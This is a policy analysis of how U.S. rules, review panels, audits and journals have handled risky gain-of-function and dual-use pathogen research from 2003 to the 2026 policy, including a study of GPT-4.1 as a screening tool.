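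Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, the project needs no DURC review because the virus is not on the list. The IBC would still check the laboratory's containment.

Under the 2024 policy, the virus is on the Category 1 list because of its risk group. One of the nine outcomes is altering an animal pathogen so that vaccination no longer protects against it. If experts think there is a non-trivial chance of this, the institution and the funding agency must decide whether someone could misuse the results to threaten agriculture or public health. If so, the project needs the agency's approval and a plan to reduce the risks. The project falls into Category 2 only if the virus could cause a human pandemic or the work might enable it to.

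Under the 2026 policy, three careful reviewers could reach three different conclusions. One might classify the project as DGOF research, which can't have federal money, because the laboratory seeks to make a virus that escapes the vaccine and an escape could ruin the cattle trade. Another might refer it to the national board because the aim is a better vaccine and the chance of a more dangerous virus is small but not trivial. If the altered forms already circulate on farms, a third might conclude that the project adds no danger and needs no special review. The footnote about benefits would help the laboratory's case, but it includes no guidance on how much weight a better vaccine should get.

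If the virus were milder and in Risk Group 2, both earlier policies would probably let the project through without extra review, but the 2026 reviewers would still face the same questions.

### How many projects each definition caught

Few public figures show how many projects the rules catch, partly because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, does not always share key information about its risk reviews, as GAO found. The 2024 policy caught no projects because it never started. For earlier federal reviews of enhanced pathogens, probably those under P3CO, Upworthy Science's *Are the gains from gain-of-function research worth the risks?* cites NIH's policy office as saying that only two projects received funding. By comparison, NIH funded about 11,000 grant applications in 2022 alone.

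Published papers give a rough idea of how common such research is. Godbold and colleagues found 20,099 papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract. Nearly three-quarters were about human genes, often in cancer or inherited disease, and did not mention a microbe. Among the rest, they found 86 experimental papers that looked like DGOF research. More than half of these were about drug resistance, mostly in natural strains. Of the other 39, only 15 described experiments that produced one of the seven effects.

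This search also missed relevant work, because most scientists who do such research don't use the phrase "gain of function." The team separately collected 62 papers in which researchers tested a disease-related gene from one microbe in another. It judged that most of these met the definition of DGOF research, but only 12 mentioned gain of function in the title or abstract.

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, searched more widely. They took 52,713 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) and kept the 2,361 that contained keywords from the 2024 policy and an international export-control list. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score the titles and abstracts of the latest 1,000, and it flagged 114 for at least one DURC category. At that rate, it would flag about 270 of the 2,361, or 0.5% of all the preprints. This estimate is very rough because nobody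 checked the model's scores against expert judgement on a large scale.

Neither team counted projects that a real committee had reviewed, and neither fully tested for societal consequences, so an official count could be much lower. The results do fit the conclusion of a workshop of scientists with differing views on this research, which found that such work is a very small fraction of biology (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023, *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*). If that is right, the main drawback of a broad definition is the time spent checking harmless projects. Under the 2026 policy, institutions that receive federal life sciences money must check all their life sciences research against the definitions.

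### What biosafety staff said about the 2024 policy

In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers met for two days in Reno, Nevada, to discuss the 2024 policy, which institutions were then preparing for. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) analyses the transcripts. The organizers invited participants through professional networks rather than at random, but many of them would have had to put the policy into practice. Most supported its purpose, but many said they did not know how to apply it or explain it to scientists.

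Undefined terms were a common complaint. One participant asked how anyone was supposed to define "directly" and "reasonably", although the policy defined "reasonably anticipated" and had dropped "directly" from the older DURC definition. Another pointed out that researchers alter the host range of BSL-2 organisms "all the time" and worried about having to review every *E. coli* project on campus, but the Category 1 list left out most organisms of that kind. These misreadings are evidence that the policy was hard to follow, since the readers were professionals with a reason to read it closely.

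The worry about *E. coli* makes more sense under the 2026 policy, which no longer has a list to exclude ordinary laboratory strains. Only the test of societal consequences now keeps them out of extra review.

Participants disagreed about how to fix the problem. Some wanted exact definitions, and one suggested the graded confidence levels that intelligence agencies use. Others thought that arguing over words distracted from the policy's intent. Many asked for case studies of real projects that explained what had caused concern in each. One participant said that people need guidance, but that once there is a list, anything that isn't on it is "automatically okay".

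Another participant predicted that researchers would become "wordsmiths" who learned to describe their work in ways that avoided review. This is probably a bigger problem for outcome tests than for lists, because researchers can easily describe an experiment's expected result in mild language but would struggle to hide which virus their laboratory has ordered. Under the 2026 policy, the researcher makes the first judgement about the outcome, subject to later checks.

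### What lists miss, and where outcome tests divide reviewers

Godbold and colleagues identified 15 papers that show what a list can miss. None of the viruses or bacteria in them was a select agent, so the 2012 and 2014 policies would not have covered the work. Two of the papers were about HIV and its relatives in apes and monkeys, and Category 1 explicitly left out HIV. But a microbe can become somewhat more harmful without threatening society, so some of these experiments might not meet the second half of the 2026 test. The lists may have missed a lot of research that technically fits the definition, most of which may not have been dangerous.

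New agents are a more serious gap, because a list can't include a virus that nobody has discovered or made yet. The 2024 policy tried to address this by covering human pathogens with no risk group if official guidance called for handling them at BSL-3 or BSL-4. If there was no guidance either, the institution had to make its own assessment of the agent.

Relying on judgement has its own problems, because even specialists disagree. Godbold's team gave 22 virology papers to three people who each had at least 15 years' experience in biodefence or virology. They agreed that nine papers described DGOF research and that six did not, and they split on the other seven. The real level of disagreement could be higher, because the most experienced of the three gave verdicts first and the other two then said whether they agreed. One paper appears in the results as both unanimous and split, so the counts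 may be off by one.

The definition leaves some borderline cases unclear. One is whether making a mild virus more harmful, but no worse than an existing strain, counts as enhancing it. In another case, the researchers seem to have expected a more dangerous virus but did not get one, and two of the three specialists decided that this was not DGOF research. A funding agency would have had to decide from the expectation alone, without knowing the result.

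An outcome test can also flag far too much research if reviewers apply it literally. According to a commentary in Science-Based Medicine, NIH classed bacteria as dangerous because they resisted kanamycin, an antibiotic that scientists routinely use to pick out successfully modified cells. The antibiotics that doctors use still worked against the bacteria, according to the commentary. This is one critic's account, but a reviewer who looked only for new resistance could easily make such a mistake.

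A lot of useful research also falls in the same area. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, looked at publications on experiments that add or remove functions in pathogens and found that about 24% were related to vaccine development. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, a 2021 article, notes that even growing cells in a dish can lead to a gain of some function. It proposes concentrating on four changes in pathogens: wider host range, easier transmission, greater ability to cause disease, and escape from medical countermeasures. These would be easier to explain than seven outcomes, but they would not settle how likely a change has to be before the research needs extra review.

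If the biological precedent holds, a committee at a shared compute facility would have to make a similar choice. It could list the kinds of model or training data that always need review. Applicants could check the list in minutes, but it would miss dangerous kinds of job that nobody had thought of. Or the committee could ask what the finished model might be able to do, but it would have to expect its reviewers to disagree. Experience in biology suggests using a list to decide the easy cases quickly and asking about possible outcomes for jobs the list leaves out, as the 2024 policy partly did. Nobody knows how well that combination would have worked in practice.

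### The dispute over the 2026 wording

Even some scientists who want tighter rules dislike the wording of the new policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest of news coverage, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, as saying that agencies could implement the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins University, is more critical and believes the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

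The government argues that danger depends more on what researchers do with an agent than on which agent it is. Cobb (2026) reports in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that HHS and NIH both welcomed the policy. Its defenders can also point out that some flexibility is unavoidable in a fast-moving field, that agencies have until mid-November to publish guidance, and that the White House must clear the agencies' plans to keep them consistent. Many of the 2024 participants had wanted this kind of guidance.

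The penalties make the vagueness riskier for institutions and researchers. Those that break the rules can lose current funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. A legal briefing on Mondaq adds that false certifications could lead to claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. It advises institutions to develop "defensible procedures" for telling a substantial risk from a mere potential. A cautious university might label every doubtful project potential DGOF research or advise its scientists not to apply. Godbold and colleagues think it likely that scientists are already hesitating to submit important proposals, but they offer no measure of this.

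Lipsitch's criticism seems better supported than Gronvall's claim about the motives behind the text, because the text does allow very different readings, as the cattle example shows. Good guidance could narrow the range of readings considerably, especially if it explained "substantial risk" with worked examples.

### RAND's proposal for objective criteria

RAND, an American policy research institute, published *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 2 September 2026. The paper recommends that federal agencies adopt a single transparent framework with defined criteria for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which both experts and AI systems could use in their reviews. It builds on RAND's earlier work on assessing high-risk research and is a working paper, which RAND circulates for comment from other researchers.

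Godbold's team, which includes a researcher from the same RAND centre, suggests that reviewers use the seven effects alongside a catalogue of what known disease-related genes do, with examples of past decisions. This would help most with experiments that move a well-studied gene into another microbe. The team acknowledges that reviewers cannot tell from a pathogen's genes how much danger it would pose to the public. The catalogue would also need regular updates.

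AI reviewers may apply even clear criteria inconsistently. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each preprint three times on 17 criteria, changing the order of the categories each time. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.80 before they rely on a result, and at least 0.67 for a tentative one. GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 on eight criteria and 0.80 on none.

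A second model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, had more uneven results. It exceeded 0.80 on two criteria but reached 0.67 on only five. The two models also disagreed widely. GPT-4.1 gave the preprints an average score of 1.16 out of 5, while gpt-oss-120b gave them 0.19. Two universities that followed the same written criteria could therefore send very different numbers of projects to review if they used different models.

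The categories may partly explain the inconsistency. Sharma's team gives some of them different names in different parts of the paper, and the categories do not exactly match the nine outcomes in the 2024 policy. Both models are also well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so newer systems might be more consistent. The study cannot show whether any of the scores were right. A better test would have AI systems and a panel of experts judge the same proposals independently. It could reasonably start with Godbold's 22 papers, because the three specialists wrote down their reasons.

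## What happens when a proposal goes to a national review body?

American universities review nearly all risky biology themselves, but since 2017 a few proposals have also gone to a national panel. Under the P3CO framework, the panel was a group at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department. By mid-2025 it had reviewed four projects. The July 2026 policy replaces the panel with the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single board for the whole government.

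### How a proposal reached the HHS panel

HHS adopted its version of the P3CO framework in 2017, ending the funding pause that began in 2014. The framework replaced a narrower procedure for proposed research that might make H5N1 influenza spread through the air between mammals, according to HHS's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*.

A proposal started in the ordinary grant competition, where independent scientists judged its merit. If the agency was considering funding it, staff had to decide whether they "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, one that research had made more transmissible or virulent. The framework exempted surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing wild viruses, and vaccine development and production.

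NIH's infectious disease institute handled all four projects. A programme officer there flagged possible cases, and a committee decided which to refer, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) explains that if the committee thought a project needed the panel's review, the researchers could accept the review, change or remove the relevant work, or submit a new proposal. Some researchers may therefore have dropped an experiment before the panel heard of it, so the number of cases probably understates the framework's effect.

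The panel included specialists in biosafety, biosecurity, vaccines and treatments, law, ethics and public health. They received an analysis of the project's risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks, and they judged it against eight criteria, which an older HHS page lists:

- independent experts have found the science sound;
- the pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic;
- the potential benefits to society justify the risks;
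- no safer method would answer the question equally well;
- the researcher and the institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents;
- the researchers are likely to communicate their results responsibly;
- the type of funding allows officials to oversee the work throughout;
- the research is ethically justifiable.

The safety review required the pathogen to be a credible pandemic threat, presumably so that nobody would make a dangerous virus to study a threat that nature is unlikely to produce.

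The panel then told the funding agency whether the research was acceptable and what should change. The agency did not have to follow this advice, but it had to report its decision to the panel and the White House science office. HHS officials told GAO that the advice was not binding because the National Security Council had decided that only the agency awarding a grant could approve the money or attach conditions to it. The advice still seems to have influenced NIH. GAO examined the two awards that NIH made after a review and found that their conditions, such as extra reporting, matched the panel's recommendations.

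### The four projects

By September 2022 the panel had reviewed three proposals. HHS's newer list adds a fourth, from 2024.

| Referred | Subject | Panel's advice | What NIH did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 influenza spreads through the air | Acceptable with changes | Released the funds in 2019 |
| 2018 | How avian influenza viruses spread between mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released the funds in 2019 |
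| 2019 | Part of the work of a network of influenza research centres | HHS's accounts differ | Funded only the work without enhanced pathogens |
| 2024 | Not public, but mostly work with enhanced pathogens | Not acceptable as proposed | Funded none of it |

According to the older HHS page, the panel found some of the enhanced-pathogen work in the 2019 project acceptable if the researchers took extra precautions, but the institute chose to spend the money on other methods. GAO gave much the same account in 2023. According to the newer HHS list, the panel found that this work was "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed". Both could be literally true, since work that needs extra precautions is not acceptable as proposed. But NIH was more cautious than its advisers in the older account, while it followed their advice in the newer one. With only four cases, that difference matters to anyone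 studying how non-binding advice works.

The panel asked for changes or objected to part of the work in every project it reviewed. Local biosafety committees rarely refuse anything, but they see a lot of routine work, whereas the panel saw only proposals that had already worried someone at NIH.

The two projects from 2018 also show how long researchers can wait. Both won funding in 2013, and the pause stopped the relevant experiments in October 2014. NIH did not release the money until 2019. Most of the delay came before anyone referred the projects to the panel, because the government was still deciding what the panel should be.

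Four projects is a small number. NIH officials told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 the agency supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the old DURC list. Most would not have met the P3CO definition, which covered only enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. But NIH staff had to pick out the few that did, and the panel had no way to check their choices.

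### What GAO found in 2023

GAO assessed the framework against five criteria it uses for any body that oversees rare but severe risks, including those in nuclear safety: the ability to carry out reviews, openness, technical expertise, independence and the power to enforce requirements. The framework fell short on reviews and openness. GAO could not judge the panel's expertise because HHS did not publish the members' qualifications.

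The panel could review only what a funding agency sent, and HHS had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", the phrase agencies used to decide what to send. One expert told GAO that some people could take it to mean "more likely than not" and others to mean certainty. The framework referred readers to examples in a 2016 report, but these only repeated the definition. HHS officials acknowledged that more clarity would help. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough, although NIH's infectious disease institute had written extra guidance telling its staff to err on the side of inclusion.

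That guidance probably made the vague wording less harmful, because the institute made all the referrals. But cautious staff could still correctly apply a narrow definition and let through a project that critics thought dangerous, as NIH did with the bat coronavirus grant at the center of the Wuhan dispute.

HHS officials justified the secrecy by saying that staff had received threats because people believed they were involved in gain-of-function research. They also wanted to protect researchers' unpublished ideas and let reviewers criticize proposals frankly. GAO accepted that some information was sensitive, but pointed out that NIH publishes how it selects its ordinary grant reviewers and what expertise they need. HHS could do the same for the panel.

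Two other gaps lay outside the framework. One was private research, which HHS does not oversee unless it involves agents on the select agent list. White House officials could not tell GAO how much privately funded research on enhanced pathogens there was. The other was the lack of a single body to evaluate the country's high-containment laboratories as a whole. GAO had recommended one in 2009, but the White House disagreed.

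The other gap opens during an emergency, when officials may have to choose between slowing the response and leaving some risky experiments outside the programme. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had not put the virus that causes COVID-19 on the select agent list, because laboratories would then have had to report every positive patient sample and register before working on vaccines. The law lets the government waive these rules for at most 60 days, and the pandemic had already lasted more than two years. In November 2021 CDC did list certain laboratory-made hybrids of the 2003 SARS virus and the COVID-19 virus, after an institution volunteered its plans for such work.

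GAO asked HHS to define "reasonably anticipated", to publish more about the panel and to assess the risk from the 60-day limit. HHS agreed to the last and neither agreed nor disagreed with the other two.

### The advisory board's recommendations

In February 2022 the government had also asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), its advisers on dual-use research, whether the P3CO framework was working. In an early draft, NSABB (2022) argued that reviewers should consider what pathogen an experiment might produce, not the context of the work. This would have brought some surveillance and vaccine research into review. NSABB acknowledged this drawback and asked for a way to keep reviews from unduly delaying research critical to public health or national security.

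On 27 January, NSABB (2023) discussed a draft report that combined the work of two groups, one on P3CO and one on the DURC policies. The board found the P3CO definitions too narrow because they focused on "highly transmissible" and "highly virulent" pathogens, according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity advisers endorse tighter pathogen research reviews and recommendations*. A virus that spread very easily but killed few of those it infected could cause a disaster without meeting both criteria. The DURC group thought the DURC policies had strengthened oversight, but only for a small fraction of the life sciences.

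According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), the draft also recommended monitoring research for enhanced pathogens from start to finish, making review and approval more transparent, and overseeing research at foreign institutions to an equivalent standard. The board also wanted the government to work with publishers on information hazards and to bring its separate biosafety and biosecurity rules closer together. The final version, with changes from the January meeting, went to the HHS Secretary in March 2023, according to NIH's *Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board* (2023).

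Critics disagreed about whether the draft went too far or not far enough. The Center for Health Security (2023), at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed many of the recommendations but was "seriously concerned" that the draft left out several of the most important changes it had proposed the previous summer. It also suggested similar rules for pathogens that could threaten people or food supplies through animals and plants. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2023) in *The New York Times*, 150 virologists warned in a commentary that cumbersome rules would hold back pandemic preparation. The virologist Seema Lakdawala told the board that more regulation could interfere with efforts to track the bird flu epidemic then killing millions of chickens.

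The government accepted much of the board's argument in its May 2024 policy, which covered a wider range of pathogens and defined "reasonably anticipated". But the executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace that policy, and the July 2026 policy has taken its place.

### What the 2026 audit established

In January 2026, GAO published an audit of how four HHS agencies review pathogen research and found their procedures consistent with federal biosafety guidance. Reviewers identify the risks of the pathogen and the experiment, then judge whether the precautions are good enough. If not, the agency can ask for changes or refuse the project.

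This finding covers only written procedures, since GAO did not examine whether staff followed them. The agencies also had different attitudes to risk. The HHS office that funds vaccines and treatments for emergencies told GAO that it did not fund gain-of-function research. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said that they had never refused a pathogen project because of its risks, but that their committees did not approve a project until researchers had dealt with every concern. As with the local committees, the lack of refusals could mean that review was weak or that researchers fixed problems before approval.

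GAO's main complaint was again about openness. HHS publishes its short list of P3CO cases, and the Federal Select Agent Program publishes how many restricted experiments it approves and denies each year. But the public does not see how DURC reviews turned out, what precautions the agencies required or how many high-risk projects they supported. HHS agencies already send much of this information to the White House, most recently in December 2024, so publishing totals would take little extra work. Some agency officials told GAO they supported doing so. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised more transparency once a new policy was in place.

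By December 2025, HHS had not carried out GAO's 2023 recommendations on defining terms and publishing more about the panel. This was unusual, because HHS and other departments had completed all but nine of the 58 recommendations GAO had made on pathogen research over the previous decade. The executive order may be part of the reason, since HHS had little incentive to refine a framework that the White House was about to replace.

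### Why a clean record proves little

In the literature it reviewed for the 2026 audit, GAO found no accident, illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from gain-of-function research of concern, its term for experiments that could make a microbe more dangerous to people. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed did not identify one either. The eighth said that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". One of the other seven thought a laboratory accident was a possible cause of the pandemic but considered other explanations plausible too.

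Although supporters of the research can take this record as reassuring, it is almost no evidence of whether review works, because serious accidents would probably be rare even without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance each year of an accident clearly traceable to this research was 1% without review and 0.5% with it. Over eight years, the chance of a clean record would be about 92% without review and 96% with it. The record would have to stay clean for almost 600 years before it was 20 times as likely with review as without it.

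Even a known accident might be hard to interpret. Proof that the pandemic began in a laboratory would not by itself show that the HHS panel had judged badly, because the disputed NIH grant never reached it. Any failure would lie in the definition or in the decision not to refer the grant. An accident at a laboratory without federal money would provide no evidence about the panel.

The benefits of this research are just as hard to measure. GAO's experts split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments, so nobody can say with confidence what the public loses when a panel refuses a project.

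Reviewers' decisions are easier to test than their effect on safety. An auditor could give independent experts a random sample of the proposals that agencies did not refer and count how many the experts think should have gone to the panel. The auditor could also have two groups judge the same proposals separately. HHS published no such test of the P3CO panel, and the panel's four cases would have been too few to learn much from its decisions. The new board will have the power to do something close to the first test.

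### What the new board will decide

Under the U.S. government's 2026 policy, the researcher signs an attestation before applying. An official chosen by the institution certifies that the application is accurate and truthful, and the institution attests that the researcher classified the project correctly. The funding agency then checks the attestations for all the proposals it is considering and looks for cases that researchers have missed. After these checks, the ITPRB advises the agency using a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which the researcher writes with the institutional review entity (IRE).

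The mitigation plan must include changes to the experiment that ensure the work does not become dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. It can also include limits on who enters the laboratory, better cybersecurity, controls on sharing technology, and a warning to journals before the researchers submit a paper.

The HHS panel asked whether a project's benefits justified its risks, and it could approve a dangerous experiment if they did. The ITPRB still considers benefits, but its main job is to make sure that a project is not DGOF research, which the policy bars from federal funding however useful it might be. The panel's two approvals from 2018 show the difference. HHS judged that both projects could proceed with changes and that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well. Under the 2026 policy, research intended to make avian influenza spread more easily between mammals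 would probably be barred from federal funding.

The board will include officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. Intelligence and defence agencies can share information with it. The board must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, which should address one of GAO's complaints about the HHS panel. The policy doesn't specify whether the names will be public, though, and officials who worried about threats to staff in 2022 may well have the same worry about a board with a higher profile.

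The board's independence is less clear than its name suggests. The funding agencies will set it up with other departments, and government officials will sit on it. The policy leaves the board to write its own charter, procedures and criteria, so much will depend on documents it has not yet published.

### Deadlines, audits and penalties

The ITPRB has 90 days to make its recommendation, counted from when it receives the review materials. This excludes the weeks or months that the researcher and the IRE spend writing them. The policy sets no penalty for a late recommendation and does not let a project go ahead if the board misses the deadline.

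An agency head who wants the 30-day urgent review must first consult the White House science adviser and the national security adviser. The project must be either necessary to respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency or critical to national security, and its potential benefits must exceed its potential risks. This is somewhat circular, because officials have to weigh the benefits against the risks before the board does. Still, an emergency route is better than the choice CDC faced over the COVID-19 virus, at least if the board can finish a review in 30 days.

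The audit power is probably the biggest improvement on P3CO. The board may randomly check up to 25% of negative attestations each year, so it will no longer depend entirely on what others choose to send it. A random sample would show how often researchers and institutions misclassify their work, which nobody has measured before. But the policy sets no minimum, so a board that audited nothing would still comply. The board must report publicly each year on its recommendations, without releasing sensitive information, but the policy doesn't specifically require it to report on the audits or publish the error rate they find. The funding agencies will send separate annual reports to the White House.

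The penalties include loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years. They apply to a deliberately false attestation, but they can also apply to a researcher who fails to recognize and report that a project has unexpectedly become DGOF research. The government may treat a researcher's violation as the institution's own. Every award must also include a statement that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue over a false certification.

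These penalties are much heavier than anything NIH normally does to a local biosafety committee. They give applicants who are unsure whether to declare a project a reason to do so, but declaring it means extra paperwork and perhaps months of waiting. A researcher who thinks an audit is unlikely, and who can plausibly argue that the project is harmless, may still prefer a negative attestation. The penalties will therefore work better if researchers expect the board to use its audit power.

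### No review, no funding

As of early October 2026, agencies have until 18 October to establish the ITPRB and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. The suspension of federally funded potential DGOF research, which began with the 2025 executive order, continues until both the guidance and the new review mechanisms are in place.

The timetable could also slip without anyone breaking the rules. The policy gives departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue implementation guidance. Institutions have the same 180 days to set up their IREs, and must have their own procedures in place before a potential DGOF proposal can go to an agency. If the board received its first complete set of documents on 16 January and took the full 90 days, it would make its first recommendation in mid-April 2027, almost two years after the order.

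The last pause lasted longer than that, from October 2014 until HHS adopted the P3CO framework in 2017. GAO counted 21 projects or awards with experiments subject to the pause.

A suspension of this kind sets the default for when no reviewer has made a decision. Under P3CO, a proposal that nobody referred went through the normal grant process and could receive money. Now a project in the potential DGOF category gets no money until the board has reviewed it. This is safer if the category contains many dangerous projects. If it contains mostly vaccine studies and routine work on drug resistance, the delay harms the public and provides little protection. The broad wording of the 2026 definitions makes this second case a real possibility.

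A shared compute facility would likewise need to decide whether a flagged job runs or waits when its review committee is late, short of members or not yet set up. If the job ran, applicants would gain from overloading the committee. Making it wait would give more control to the committee, but also to any state that could delay the appointment of members. The facility could limit that state's power by naming a substitute panel in its founding rules, which the 2026 policy does not do for the ITPRB.

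## What can journals stop once the research is done?

A funding agency can stop an experiment before it happens. By the time a journal editor reads about it, the researchers already know the result, and some of their colleagues probably do too. The editor controls only what the journal prints. Leading journals have had a common position on dangerous papers since 2003, but they have almost never refused one.

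### The editors' statement and the Fink report

In early 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents reported that they had made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Other scientists worried that the finding might apply to smallpox. After the anthrax letters that autumn, the worry spread to published biology in general. As Rappert recounts in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014), Congress then required federal agencies to protect "sensitive but unclassified" information, and scientists feared that officials would apply this to basic research.

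In February 2003 the Journal Editors and Authors Group, an informal group of 32 people, mostly editors at US-based journals, published its *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*. The signatories included the editors of *Nature* and *PNAS* and an official from the National Nuclear Security Administration. They agreed that an editor who thinks a paper would do more harm than good should ask for changes or reject it, and that published papers should still contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work.

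Some observers saw this as an attempt to head off government regulation, as Hagmann reported in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow objected in *“Statement on scientific publication and security” fails to provide necessary guidelines* (2003) that editors now had a duty to screen papers but no usable guidance on how to do it.

The Fink report, published late that year but dated 2004, gave reviewers more definite guidance by listing seven kinds of experiment to look for. Gerald Fink of MIT, who had also signed the editors' statement, chaired the committee that wrote it. Six of the seven kinds, such as defeating a vaccine or changing which hosts a microbe infects, remain in the 2012 DURC policy's list of effects. The policy dropped the seventh, which was work that would help someone turn a microbe into a weapon.

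According to a later National Academies report, the committee wanted informed scientists and doctors to discuss such work before it began or, failing that, before it was published in full. Existing biosafety committees would handle the discussion before work began, leaving journals as the fallback.

### From flag to decision

A biosecurity review at a journal starts when someone flags a manuscript. *PNAS* and *Science* ask authors to identify their work as possible DURC and warn them that security experts may comment on it. The American Society for Microbiology's referee form has checkboxes that alert the editor when ticked, according to *Science Editor*, the magazine of the Council of Science Editors.

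Besides using referees, ASM has software search every manuscript sent to its 16 journals for worrying words, including the names of select agents, and has someone check each one against a set of questions, as *Biorisk Management Case Study* describes. A paper that still looks worrying goes to the editor-in-chief and then to a committee that includes members of the NSABB, the government's advisory board on dual-use research. Few journals have that much expertise in-house. *Environmental Health Perspectives*, for example, has told authors since 2010 that it will seek outside advice if its editors are concerned.

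The second panel must then weigh the harm against the benefit. After its first major case, the NSABB listed questions for doing this. Could someone directly misuse the information to harm people, crops, animals or the environment? Does it reveal a weakness in public health defences? How soon could someone use it? Would the public misunderstand it?

In principle, an editor can publish a dual-use paper, edit it or refuse it. In practice, Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) write in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, editors have almost always published such papers in full, usually after asking for added detail on safety precautions and often with an editorial on the work's scientific value. Both sat on the NSABB for its first nine years, so they know the practice well, but they are also defending a system they helped to run.

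### The H5N1 papers

The NSABB's hardest case came in 2011, when the two groups behind the disputed H5N1 research submitted their papers, Ron Fouchier's at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands to *Science* and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison to *Nature*. The US government learned of the manuscripts and asked the board whether the journals should publish them. The fear was that anyone with basic training in virology could use the results to make a virus that could cause a pandemic.

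The board first advised the journals to publish both papers without certain details, including genetic sequences, but nobody found a workable way to do this. Under a 1985 presidential directive, classification is the only way the government may restrict the reporting of fundamental research it funds, unless a statute provides otherwise. Classifying these papers made little sense because scientists had already done the work in open laboratories. Export controls were the only possible middle course, but they do not cover conversations between Americans inside the United States.

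Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, later told the National Academies why even a lawful redaction would have been difficult to administer. Someone would have to hold the missing data and decide who could see it, and a university or public health laboratory that received it would have to keep it confidential. He also thought redaction would prevent other scientists from checking the work and building on it. In 2012 *Nature* adopted a general policy against removing key findings or sending them only to selected readers.

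While the argument went on, about 40 influenza researchers began a moratorium on this kind of work that lasted a year. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting heard further, unpublished information about the experiments. They concluded that the journals should print both papers in full once the authors and officials had worked out how to explain them to the public.

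The NSABB met again in late March 2012 and recommended publishing revised versions of both papers, one of them by a vote of 12 to 6. The board said that new information had made the results look less immediately useful to an attacker and more useful to public health. Both papers appeared that year, with changes to the text but their scientific information intact.

One member protested in a letter to NIH that was leaked to the press. The member saw a bias towards "how to get us out of this difficult situation" and expected the same thing to happen the next time. The public record isn't enough to judge whether this was fair, because some of the new information was never public and the board had no set method for weighing harm against benefit. The board cited its 2007 framework in support of its decision, but the framework set out who should review a paper and, as Rappert notes, not how to do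 that weighing. By March the members were probably also answering a different question, because the middle course they had thought they could choose in 2011 had turned out to be unworkable, though six of them still voted no on one paper.

The Congressional Research Service (2012) concluded that the affair exposed flaws in how the government weighed the benefits of such research against its security risks. The first DURC policy, released in March 2012, was partly a response.

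### The botulinum toxin paper

A journal did withhold information a year later, in 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that appeared to resist every available antitoxin. They consulted several federal agencies and agreed with the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to leave out the toxin's genetic sequence until a treatment existed. No directive prevented this, because the researchers themselves wanted to withhold the sequence.

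Other scientists could not check the claim or start work on a treatment without the sequence. Later research showed that existing antitoxins worked against the toxin, so the danger was smaller than first thought. Withholding the sequence was a reasonable precaution given what was known in 2013, but it probably delayed the discovery that the precaution was unnecessary. If the threat had been real, withholding the sequence would also have delayed a treatment.

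Information hazards are difficult to manage because the people who could do harm with a result and the people who could defend against it often need the same details. Defenders of openness generally assume that knowledge can't be contained once it exists. Rappert questions this because reading a result does not give someone the practical skill to reproduce it, and governments can limit the spread of skills to some extent. The need for skill also makes publication less dangerous, since a paper alone would not be enough for most readers.

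### How often journals act

The available counts are old and come mostly from the publishers themselves.

| Journals | Manuscripts | Singled out for dual-use concerns | Refused for that reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals, sample taken after the 2003 statement | 16,000 | 3 | Not reported |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 in biology | 28 | 0 |
| *Nature*, 2015–2016 | Not reported | 6 | 0 |

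ASM's editors sent about one manuscript in 5,300 for extra review. Nature's publisher identified about one in 2,600 as potentially dual-use. Outside bodies have seen even fewer manuscripts. The NSABB, which the government established in 2004, had reviewed only six by 2017. That year, the National Academies concluded that there had been few detailed reviews and few cases in which anyone restricted information.

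Editors and advisory bodies also cleared the famous papers on the 1918 influenza virus, H7N1 influenza and the synthesis of horsepox for publication, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, a 2021 article.

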